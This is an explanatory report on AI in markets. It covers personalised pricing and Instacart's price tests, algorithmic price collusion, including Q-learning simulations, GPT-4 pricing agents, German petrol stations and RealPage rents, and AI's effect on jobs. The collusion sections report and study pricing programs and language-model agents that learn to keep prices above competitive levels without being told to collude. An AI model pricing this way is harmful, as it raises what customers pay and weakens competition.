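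The average loss is small, but the effects vary widely between riders. About 62.5% would be better off than under uniform pricing. According to *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, the surplus of the riders most sensitive to both price and waiting would almost triple, while the least sensitive would lose about half of theirs.

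Whether this redistribution is welcome depends on who the riders who are less sensitive to price are. CCIA argues that price-sensitive customers are often poorer, so personalised pricing can help the people who most need a discount. Castillo's Houston data offer some support, since richer riders there were less sensitive to fares. But people in trouble can also be insensitive to price. Someone rushing to a hospital may accept any fare, and software trained on past choices could treat that person like a wealthy rider in a hurry.

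Liftago could also raise its profit without personal data by charging everyone more for a fast pick-up and less for a slow one, as Uber and Lyft do when they offer a discount for waiting. In the simulation, this would earn about two thirds of the extra profit from basing prices on each rider's impatience, and would leave riders slightly better off than uniform pricing.

The simulation assumes that drivers would stay with Liftago after their profits collapsed. That is reasonable in the short run because they earn most of their income elsewhere. On a bigger platform, many would probably leave, which would limit how far the platform could cut their profits.

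### How competition changes the result

Neither study shows what happens when rivals start personalising their prices too. That can turn the result around.

In a simple example, two cafés sit at opposite ends of a street, and each can make a coffee for $1. Everyone on the street buys one coffee a day. People at either end would pay up to $2 extra to use the closer café, and this amount falls evenly to zero in the middle of the street. If each café has to charge everyone the same, both will charge $3. A café that cut its price would win some customers from the other café, but it would also have to give the discount to neighbours who would have come anyway.

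If both cafés can set individual prices, each can offer the other's regulars a coffee for as little as $1 without cutting the price for anyone else. A customer who prefers the closer café by 50 cents will then pay at most $1.50 there. Nobody pays more than $3, and almost everybody pays less. Both cafés earn less than they would if neither had the data.

*Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) shows that this outcome depends on market coverage, meaning how many potential customers buy from any of the firms. Personalised pricing benefits consumers and harms firms when coverage is high, for instance because there are many firms or the product is cheap to make, and does the opposite when coverage is low. With low coverage, each firm competes less with its rivals than with people's option of buying nothing, which makes it more like the lone seller with five possible buyers.

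Rhodes and Zhou find that customers can be worse off when only some firms have the data to personalise prices than when every firm does so or none does. This gives some support to Acemoglu's worry that an informed firm can use tailored offers to keep its customers away from less informed rivals.

It is hard to say which case describes a real market. Nearly everyone buys groceries, which suggests personalised grocery prices could benefit shoppers. But a delivery app has far more data on its customers than a corner shop does, which suggests the opposite. Adams and colleagues found only a small link between AI pricing jobs and markups across American public companies, so neither effect seems to have been very large on average.

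### The Instacart experiments

Instacart runs an American app for ordering groceries from supermarkets. In 2022 it bought Eversight, a company whose software runs price experiments for retailers. Instacart advertised that the software could increase a grocer's sales by 1% to 3% and the profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. It also said on its website that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment.

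Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank that also campaigns on economic issues, investigated these experiments in September 2025. It worked with Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organisation. The three groups asked volunteers to fill identical baskets from the same store at the same time, without buying anything.

The researchers ran five tests, at three Safeway stores and two Target stores. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, added 18 to 20 items to their baskets and sent in screenshots of the prices. In the fifth, volunteers met in a conference room in Washington to do the same. The researchers received prices from 437 people and could use 193 of the submissions. Some of the rest had missing items or were for the wrong size or store.

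About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Basket totals varied less, by about 7% on average, partly because a shopper could see a high price for one item and a low price for another. In Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

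Shoppers fell into groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly all shoppers belonged to one of seven groups. The researchers found no statistically meaningful link between the price differences and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. Prices also varied among the volunteers in the conference room, so their location can't have been the reason.

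One would expect this if Instacart sorted people at random, as it says it did. The study is therefore strong evidence that Instacart ran price experiments on shoppers, but it doesn't show that Instacart personalised prices. It doesn't completely rule that out either, because with 193 volunteers spread over five tests, the researchers could have missed a weak link between shoppers' characteristics and the prices they saw. The researchers also didn't have all the data that Instacart holds about its customers.

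### Where the $1,200 comes from

The study became best known for an estimate that the price differences could cost a family $1,200 a year. That is about 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart's website estimated a household of four spends on groceries each year. Groundwork Collaborative's summary calls this a possible "cost swing", but its conclusion says Instacart's tactics could cost a household that amount. ABC News' *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025) told viewers that a typical family could pay an extra $1,200.

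"Swing" is the accurate word, because the 7% describes how far apart the basket totals were. A family would pay $1,200 more only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart and saw the highest prices all year, and only in comparison with a family that always saw the lowest. If Instacart assigned people to groups at random for each short test, a family would sometimes pay more and sometimes less, and much of the difference would cancel out. Instacart made a similar objection, and added that the researchers had used a single, atypical basket.

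To measure an overcharge, we would need to know what the stores would have charged without the tests. The study doesn't have those prices, and its results are mixed. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89, and only 8% saw the lowest, $3.99. Instacart says most customers see the standard price. If so, $4.89 was probably the standard price, and the other shoppers were getting discounts. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest basket totals, which looks more like a price increase for the minority.

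The more lasting effect on shoppers would come when a grocer uses a test's results to set prices for everyone. ZipRecruiter charged its customers more for years because of the results of one experiment. Instacart says that its tests were "not designed to increase the average markup" of a retailer. A grocer could use the tests to find out that shoppers care a lot about the price of eggs and little about the price of crackers, then charge less for eggs and more for crackers. Without average prices from before and after the tests, we can't tell whether shoppers' total bills went up.

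### What Instacart did next

Instacart at first defended the tests, saying that only 10 retailers took part, that the tests were short and random, and that they used no personal data. It also objected to critics who called them dynamic pricing. The prices didn't respond to supply and demand, so the tests weren't dynamic pricing in the usual sense, but Instacart's website had advertised Eversight as a tool for "dynamic pricing".

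Instacart's claim that retailers control their own prices on the app was wrong about Target, which told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be. Instacart itself was therefore running the price tests at two of the five stores in the study, both of them Target stores.

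On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the study came out, Instacart ended all tests of item prices on its app and admitted that it had fallen short of some customers' expectations. The company still lets grocers and food brands test different discounts on different shoppers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

In 2026 Instacart promised that people shopping from the same store at the same time would always see the same item prices. It also promised never to use personal information to set those prices, and never to change them in response to supply and demand. But it will keep offering personalised coupons, which it describes as "fundamentally different from surveillance pricing" because they lower the price.

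A coupon helps customers overall only if the list price stays where it would have been without the coupon. The seller with five possible buyers could set a list price of $8 and send a $4 coupon to the three who would pay least. Everyone would then pay what they paid when the seller charged separate prices of $8 and $4, and the two people without coupons would pay $2 more than they did at the single price of $6. The shoppers with coupons would see a $4 discount, but the one who would otherwise have paid $6 would save only $2.

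## Can pricing algorithms weaken competition between sellers?

Pricing algorithms can weaken competition, and they probably have in at least one real market, German petrol stations. The evidence on American apartments also suggests this but is harder to interpret. The idea that AI programs teach themselves to collude has had the most attention, but the evidence for it comes mainly from simulations.

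To economists, sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level by not undercutting each other. The competitive level here is the price at which no seller could earn more today by changing its own price. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it has trouble reaching tacit collusion, in which sellers avoid undercutting each other without agreeing to.

Pricing software could lead to high prices in three ways. One seller's program may respond so fast that its rivals gain nothing from a price cut. Programs that learn by trial and error may settle on high prices and not undercut each other. Or rivals may all buy their pricing software from one vendor that pools their private data.

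### When a price cut stops paying

Speed is the simplest of these. Suppose two online shops, North and South, sell the same toaster, which costs each of them $10. Each day, a hundred people buy one from whichever shop is cheaper, and nobody will pay more than $20. If both shops charge $20, each sells 50 toasters and makes a profit of $500 a day.

If the shops can change their prices only once a day, North can cut its price to $19, sell all 100 toasters and make a $900 profit. South has the same reason to cut, so the price soon falls close to $10.

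Now suppose South buys software that matches North's price within a minute. If North cuts its price to $19, South does too, and the shops still split the customers. North makes about $450 instead of $500, so it does better to stay at $20. Customers pay the highest price they will accept, even though the shops have never communicated and only South has the software.

South doesn't need to be that fast. If customers arrive evenly through the day and South takes a fraction *f* of the day to respond, North's profit from the cut is

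900*f* + 450(1 − *f*)

This is more than $500 only if *f* is above one ninth, which is 2 hours and 40 minutes.

The example depends on South matching North's price and never undercutting it. If South always charged a cent less, North would sell nothing and would have to keep cutting its price. But when the products differ a little, North keeps some customers even if South is cheaper. Brown and MacKay (2023) showed that every seller's prices can then rise if some sellers can change prices faster than others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) counts this result among the main evidence on pricing software.

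### Programs that learn to charge more

The worry about self-taught collusion owes most to Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who let simple AI programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. In the main version, two sellers each chose from 15 prices, and each program took account only of the two prices from the previous round. That makes 225 possible situations with 15 possible prices in each, or 3,375 entries in the table. After every round the program updated one entry:

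new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets. The discount factor δ, set at 0.95, determines how much profit in the next round counts compared with profit now. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They had no information about how demand worked, no instructions to cooperate, and no way to communicate.

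Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both sellers would have charged about 1.93. When both programs settled on the same price, the most common one was 1.78. Calvano and colleagues measured the effect on profits as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means monopoly. The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning settings they tried. In their representative experiment it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

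High prices alone don't show collusion, because a program that has learned badly might also charge too much. So Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs whose behaviour had settled and forced one to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13% in the next round. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. In over 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more in this price war than it had gained. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. The profit gain also dropped to 16% when they reduced δ to 0.35, which fitted their explanation because punishment is less of a deterrent when future profits are given little weight.

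### Is it really punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They found the same high prices, and the same drop and recovery after one program was forced to cut its price. But when they forced one program to *raise* its price, the other usually cut its own, just as it had after an undercut. This makes it less likely that the cuts serve to discourage undercutting. In nine out of ten pairs, the programs would have returned to their usual prices from any starting point, so their recovery after a price cut was not evidence of a strategy.

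They also calculated the best way to compete against each program, allowing for its responses. Switching to it would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. The single price cut in the original test wasn't profitable, but a better-planned series of price changes would have been. The programs had stopped experimenting before they found one.

The high prices are real, but they seem to last because neither program tries the right alternative. They also fall sharply when the setup changes. Within the original pairs, prices were about 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained with different partners, and switched off further learning, that figure fell to 13%. Letting programs choose from 200 prices instead of 15 also reduced it, from 64% to 23%, and most real shops can choose from far more than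 15.

Q-learning is also slow. At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tried, a pair of programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle. A shop that changed its price every minute would need about 19 months. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls such learning impractical in live markets. A firm could first train its program in a simulation, but most of the price increase disappeared when programs met rivals they hadn't trained with. If both programs keep learning, prices can partly recover, but this takes tens of thousands more rounds.

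### Simpler software with a blind spot

According to Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, many firms use pricing software that is much simpler than Q-learning. It estimates demand from the firm's own past prices and sales, then picks the price that looks most profitable, often without accounting for rivals' prices.

That omission can push prices up. Suppose a café loses 20% of its sales if it alone raises prices by 10%, but only 5% if the café next door raises its prices by 10% too. If the two cafés' prices have tended to move together, the software's data mostly reflect the 5% drop. The software then estimates a price elasticity of around −0.5, when the true elasticity for a café acting alone is −2, and recommends a price that is too high.

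Baek and colleagues proved that this error can sustain itself. If sellers start by testing similar prices, all above or all below the competitive level, their later prices keep moving together and end up too high, sometimes as high as a monopolist's. With two sellers, at least a quarter of possible starting points lead to this result. Simulations based on the rental market around Boston gave similar results.

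In the model that Baek and colleagues used, sellers stop testing random prices after an initial period. Wu and Zeevi (2026) showed in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* that prices return to the competitive level if sellers keep testing at a steady rate, because the random changes break the link between one seller's prices and another's. They also found that a seller who takes rivals' prices into account earns more than one who ignores them. Sellers therefore have a good reason to correct the error, although constant testing costs money and rivals' prices can be hard to collect.

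The prices set by Q-learning programs also depend on the information they receive. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes simulations in which the programs reached competitive prices if the feedback after each round showed what every possible price would have earned, and higher prices if it showed only what their own price had earned.

### Language models

Language models can price above the competitive level without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) built pricing agents on GPT-4, gave them the history of prices and profits, and told them to maximise long-run profit. Pairs of agents soon charged more than the competitive price. Small differences in the wording of their instructions changed how much more they charged, though none of the instructions mentioned collusion.

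This is more worrying than the Q-learning result, because any shop could set up such an agent in an afternoon. But it is a laboratory result from a model that is now several generations old. *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out that most research on algorithmic collusion involves only two sellers. Both theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows.

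### When algorithms lower prices

Pricing programs that avoid competing too hard can lower prices. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated sellers whose software chose both a price and a bid for the advertising slot at the top of the search results. Both sellers gain if both bid less. When shoppers found it tiresome to scroll past the first few results, the programs settled on low bids, and the lower advertising costs brought prices below the competitive level.

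Zhao and Berman then looked at about 2 million products on Amazon. Prices tended to be lower where searching took more effort and sellers used more pricing software, as their model predicts. But they estimated both search effort and software use from other data, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of sellers before and after they adopted the software.

Better forecasts can also make collusion less stable. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, describes theoretical models in which a cartel member uses these forecasts to predict when demand will be high, which is when secretly undercutting the others is most profitable.

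### German petrol stations

The strongest evidence from a real market comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), who studied German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to the stations around 2017. Where just two stations competed, margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

That pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps a station price better, because a station that adopted it alone should then have gained too. In a 2020 draft, the researchers estimated that margins rose 28% where both stations adopted. The margin is a small part of the pump price. If a station keeps 8 cents on a litre, a 28% increase adds a little over 2 cents. The researchers also found in the draft that margins took about a year to start rising, which would fit programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

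The main weakness is that the researchers had no direct data on which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. A station might also have adopted the software because local conditions were already changing. To address this, they used differences in how widely each brand was adopting it, which are less likely to reflect conditions on one street. They couldn't see how the software worked, so the year's delay is only indirect evidence of learning.

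### RealPage and American rents

Landlords can look up the rents their competitors advertise, but usually not the rents tenants sign for or how many flats will be empty soon. Without this information, a landlord risks asking too much and losing tenants to a competitor. Software that draws on competitors' private records removes much of that risk, and if the competitors use it too, they can all raise rents more confidently.

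The US government accused RealPage, the country's largest provider of rent-setting software for apartment buildings, of weakening competition between landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage collected signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from landlords and used them to recommend rents to those landlords' competitors. It also alleges that the software had "guardrails", rules that overrode the usual calculation in ways that tended to push rents up, and that RealPage held meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategy. The department argued that landlords who signed up were in effect agreeing to share information and align their rents, and that the data RealPage had amassed let it monopolise the market for such software.

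Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Earlier that year, a ProPublica investigation had described how landlords used RealPage's software. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the suit in January 2025.

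*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to a settlement in November 2025 and that a judge approved it in May 2026. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Each landlord must choose its own limits on price changes, and those limits must restrict increases as much as decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (The Real Deal, 2025).

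The landlords did pay to settle the renters' claims. In October 2025, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that 26 companies had offered renters more than $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest US landlord. By the time a court gave final approval on 15 October 2026, there were 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth just under $360 million. The official claims website, the Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among the settling defendants. Strupp's headline says the case has wrapped up, but *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Robins Kaplan, one of the renters' law firms, says it continues. North Carolina was also still pursuing its own case after the federal settlement, according to the television station WSOC-TV.

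These settlements did not establish whether the software raised rents, by how much, or whether using it broke the law. The landlords who settled deny wrongdoing, and according to the claims website, the court "has not decided who is right or wrong." PYMNTS quotes RealPage as saying that its tools and its clients' use of them have been legal. The $360 million isn't an estimate of overcharging, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial even if it did nothing wrong.

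The best independent evidence comes from Calder-Wang and Kim, who compared American apartment buildings with and without pricing software between 2005 and 2019. The software made rents follow the market more closely, rising more in good times and falling more in bad ones. Zhao and Berman summarise the overall result as higher rents and lower occupancy.

Weaker competition would be expected to have those effects, but so could better pricing by each landlord alone. A manager who hates empty flats may have been charging too little, just as ZipRecruiter was before its experiment. Software that corrected this would raise rents and leave more flats empty even if no competitor used it. Landlords also chose whether to adopt the software, and those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The study supports the renters' complaint but doesn't show how much of any increase came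 from coordination.

### How much of this is AI?

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, counts simple sets of rules as algorithms in *Algorithms* (2021), and much of the evidence from real markets may involve only such rules. In the toaster example, South's software needs only one rule, to charge whatever North charges. Automated pricing was already common on Amazon in 2015, when more than a third of sellers in a sample of best-selling products used it.

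RealPage is only partly a case about AI. Its newest product is AI in the sense that it uses trained models to predict how many people will apply for a flat and how many tenants will renew. But the government's complaint was mostly about the source of the data and the guardrails. Landlords could do some of the same harm without AI by pooling their lease data in a shared spreadsheet.

The simulations are the only studies in which researchers know exactly what the software was doing, and that software was clearly AI, either a Q-learning program or GPT-4. The petrol and rent studies both use data from before ChatGPT came out, so they can't show how language models set prices for real customers.

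## How much labour has AI replaced, and what has it saved?

By late 2026 AI had replaced only a small share of labour, and most firms had saved little by using it. The clearest sign of replacement is that job prospects for young Americans are worsening in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Companies blamed AI for far more job cuts in 2026 than in 2025, but many of those cuts probably had other causes. Most of the evidence predates the best current models, which can do much more work unaided than the models of 2025.

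### When a firm hands a task to software

Economists often study automation with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats production as a set of tasks. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply, and the people who used to do it lose that work. But lower costs can lead customers to buy more, which raises demand for people in the tasks that machines can't do. New technology also creates new tasks for people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that knowing a machine's productivity isn't enough to predict whether employment will rise or fall.

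Suppose a task costs a firm $20 when an employee does it. If software can do it for $19, the firm switches and saves $1. If software can do it for $4, the firm saves $16. The employee loses $20 of paid work in both cases.

Now suppose the software also makes mistakes that cost customers $3 per task, and the firm doesn't compensate them. At $19, the firm still gains $1 by switching, but society as a whole loses $2.

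| Per task | AI at $19 | AI at $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay displaced | $20 | $20 |
| Firm's saving | $1 | $16 |
| Cost of errors to customers | $3 | $3 |
| **Net effect on society** | **−$2** | **+$13** |

The table assumes that the employee quickly finds other work worth $20. If not, the result is worse in both columns.

So-so automation replaces workers but saves too little to create much demand for workers elsewhere. Suppose a translation agency pays people $20 to draft each translation and $10 to revise it, and charges customers exactly what it spends. If AI drafts for $4, the price falls from $30 to $14. The agency now pays people $10 per translation instead of $30, so it needs three times as many orders to provide as much paid work as before. Orders could triple, because the price has more than halved. AI that drafts for $19 is so-so automation. It lowers the price only to $29, and customers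 won't triple their orders for a 3% discount.

A firm can easily misjudge what the software will cost, because someone usually has to check its work. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, include this in the firm's decision. Put simply, for each acceptable result,

cost with AI = cost of computing + hourly wage × hours of checking and correcting

If a translator earns $20 an hour and takes an hour to write a draft, AI that costs $4 to run but leaves 45 minutes of corrections costs $19 in total. A better model can therefore turn so-so automation into a large saving by making fewer mistakes, even if its price stays the same.

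Past technologies have both created and destroyed work. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found that each additional industrial robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026).

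New work also tends to appear later than job losses, and often at different firms. Esposito and Zhang calculate that between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of nearly a million a year. Computers didn't cause all of this, but anyone looking only at existing firms would have badly misjudged the change in employment.

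### What AI can do now

AI can now complete some whole pieces of paid work, which there was good reason to doubt in 2025. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures the share on which an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

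That doesn't mean that clients could give 41.3% of freelance work to AI and forget about it, since they don't know in advance which projects will fail. But it can change whether AI is worth trying. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $20 and checking it costs another $50. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. The average cost of trying AI first is then

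$70 + (1 − success rate) × $500

With a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first costs about $558 on average, so going straight to the freelancer is cheaper. At 41.3%, trying AI first costs about $364, which is 27% less than going straight to the freelancer. In this example, trying AI first saves money once it succeeds more than 14% of the time, and the best agents went from far below that rate to far above it within about a year.

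Most of the employment data predate the 41.3% score. They mainly show what firms did with weaker models, so they are a poor basis for predicting 2027.

### Job cuts that companies blame on AI

US employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, to AI. That was 160% more than a year earlier, as the Chinese financial site 中财网 reports in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

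AI's share of job cuts rose partly because other cuts fell. Government employers, for instance, announced 92% fewer cuts than in the first 11 months of 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have been about 12% of it.

The monthly figures vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, or 28% of the month's total. That was more than 16 times as many as in October, when AI's share must have been about 3%. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for much of the increase. It said in November that it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced more cuts that month than in any other since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had the most cuts of any state. If Procter & Gamble does explain the increase, November's figure consists largely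 of jobs that will disappear over several years.

In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says that consumer products makers and insurers are now citing AI, "not just technology companies". This may be a better sign of change than the total, because consumer products makers and insurers have no AI products to promote.

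Even so, these cuts are a tiny part of normal turnover in the American labour market. They averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, while employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March. The comparison is rough, since some announced cuts never happen and the count misses jobs that firms leave unfilled.

Laid-off workers rarely blame AI either. According to James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, the pollster Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to give the main reason for it in their own words. In early 2026, only 1% named AI or automation. Many others mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting, and their employers may not have told them whether AI played a part.

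### Young workers in exposed jobs

Firms can also replace labour by not hiring, which layoff counts don't include. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this in records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work language models could help with or do.

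Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many left. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people tend to have AI do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI as an aid.

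The 19% measures how far young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen behind their employment in other jobs, not the share of their jobs that AI has destroyed. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and then 50 who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The groups now number 950 and 1,050, so the exposed group is about 10% behind, although everyone still has a job. Each person who switches widens the gap twice, by shrinking one group and enlarging the other. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

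Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused the whole gap either. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, while other critics pointed to remote work or overhiring by technology companies. These explanations seem insufficient, because the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology companies and adjust for remote work and exposure to interest rates, and it kept growing long after rates peaked.

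Other problems are harder to dismiss. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. It also shrinks when the researchers adjust for education. That could mean something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of their study, adds that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

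Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked instead at whether new graduates could find work. They used a national household survey from June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for jobs. Unemployment among new graduates was not unusually high for a summer, and it hadn't risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

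Both studies can be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop contributes to the ADP gap but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's result is evidence against the idea that AI has kept large numbers of graduates out of work, but it doesn't show how many settled for a worse job.

Studies of job adverts also conflict. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the jobs site Indeed showing that American postings for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while those for senior jobs rose by 14.7%. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes a study of 110 economies in which postings for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but did not fall significantly more for junior roles. So firms may be cutting back on exposed work at every level, and the American pattern may have more to do with a weak market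 for beginners than with AI.

Esposito and Zhang compared industries instead of age groups. Up to the first quarter of 2026, they found no sign that more exposed industries were losing more existing jobs or creating more new ones. Their model predicts this if AI spreads over about seven years, because hired hours then dip by only a quarter of a percent before recovering. If the same improvement arrived all at once, hours would immediately drop by 4.6%. As they acknowledge, the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. Both work for micro1, an AI company, so they have some interest in a reassuring answer.

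### What executives report

Executives are better placed than outside researchers to know whether AI is behind a change in staffing, although they don't always have a reason to be candid. The finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to reduce American employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or just under 0.4%, with a plausible range of 262,000 to 741,000. Most of the expected losses were in finance and in services that employ skilled workers. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to shrink their workforce by 0.7%, while smaller firms expected theirs to grow very slightly.

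When asked which roles and responsibilities AI would replace, 44% of the finance chiefs in this survey named some, and half said it would replace nothing. Press reports, including *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026), often present the 44% as planning AI-related job cuts. But a firm can stop paying people to enter data without dismissing anyone, by moving them to other work or not replacing those who leave.

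The "9x" in Angelo's headline comes from dividing the 502,000 jobs by the roughly 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025. The 502,000 figure is an expected change in total employment, which also includes positions that firms leave empty, so it isn't directly comparable to a count of layoffs. Challenger's count for the first 11 months of 2026 was about two and a half times its count for all of 2025.

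Large job cuts based on work AI already does seem rare. In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) found that only 2% of executives reported large cuts tied to actual use of AI. They surveyed 1,006 executives in 11 countries, according to HRTech Cube's *Study*. They concluded that many firms were cutting jobs because of what they expected AI to do later.

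More than 90% of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect from AI on employment over the previous three years, and 89% had seen none on labour productivity, according to People Matters. This may be changing at large firms. In S&P Global's own poll, the balance among large firms shifted towards AI-related job losses over the past year.

### Why a firm might credit AI

In *Forget Layoffs*, Gartner argues that technology companies credit AI for their layoffs because investors reward them for it, and judges that 79% of "AI layoffs" had nothing to do with AI. Gartner advises companies on technology, and its figure depends heavily on how it sorted the layoffs, so the 79% is better treated as an informed opinion than as a measurement.

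However, a Financial Times analysis published in The Irish Times found that fewer than half of such announcements over the past year led to a higher share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) also found that the average share-price reaction was close to zero. Executives may still credit AI in the hope of a rise, especially after seeing what happened at Block.

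Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, cut more than 4,000 jobs in February 2026, about 40% of its workforce. Dorsey said that "a significantly smaller team" using its AI tools could do more, and the share price jumped. But Block's staff had more than tripled between 2019 and 2022, according to its annual reports, so it may have been able to cut many of these jobs without AI. Both explanations could be true, because AI can give a company with too many staff a reason to act. If Block kept up its service and its pace of new products with 40% fewer people, that would support Dorsey's account, but a higher share price on the day of the announcement can't show whether it did.

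In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that efficiency gains from AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce. But after Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts that October, he attributed them to culture and too many layers of management, according to Zillman (2026), in *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'*. Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026, and soon afterwards said it expected to invest more than $200 billion that year, much of it in data centres.

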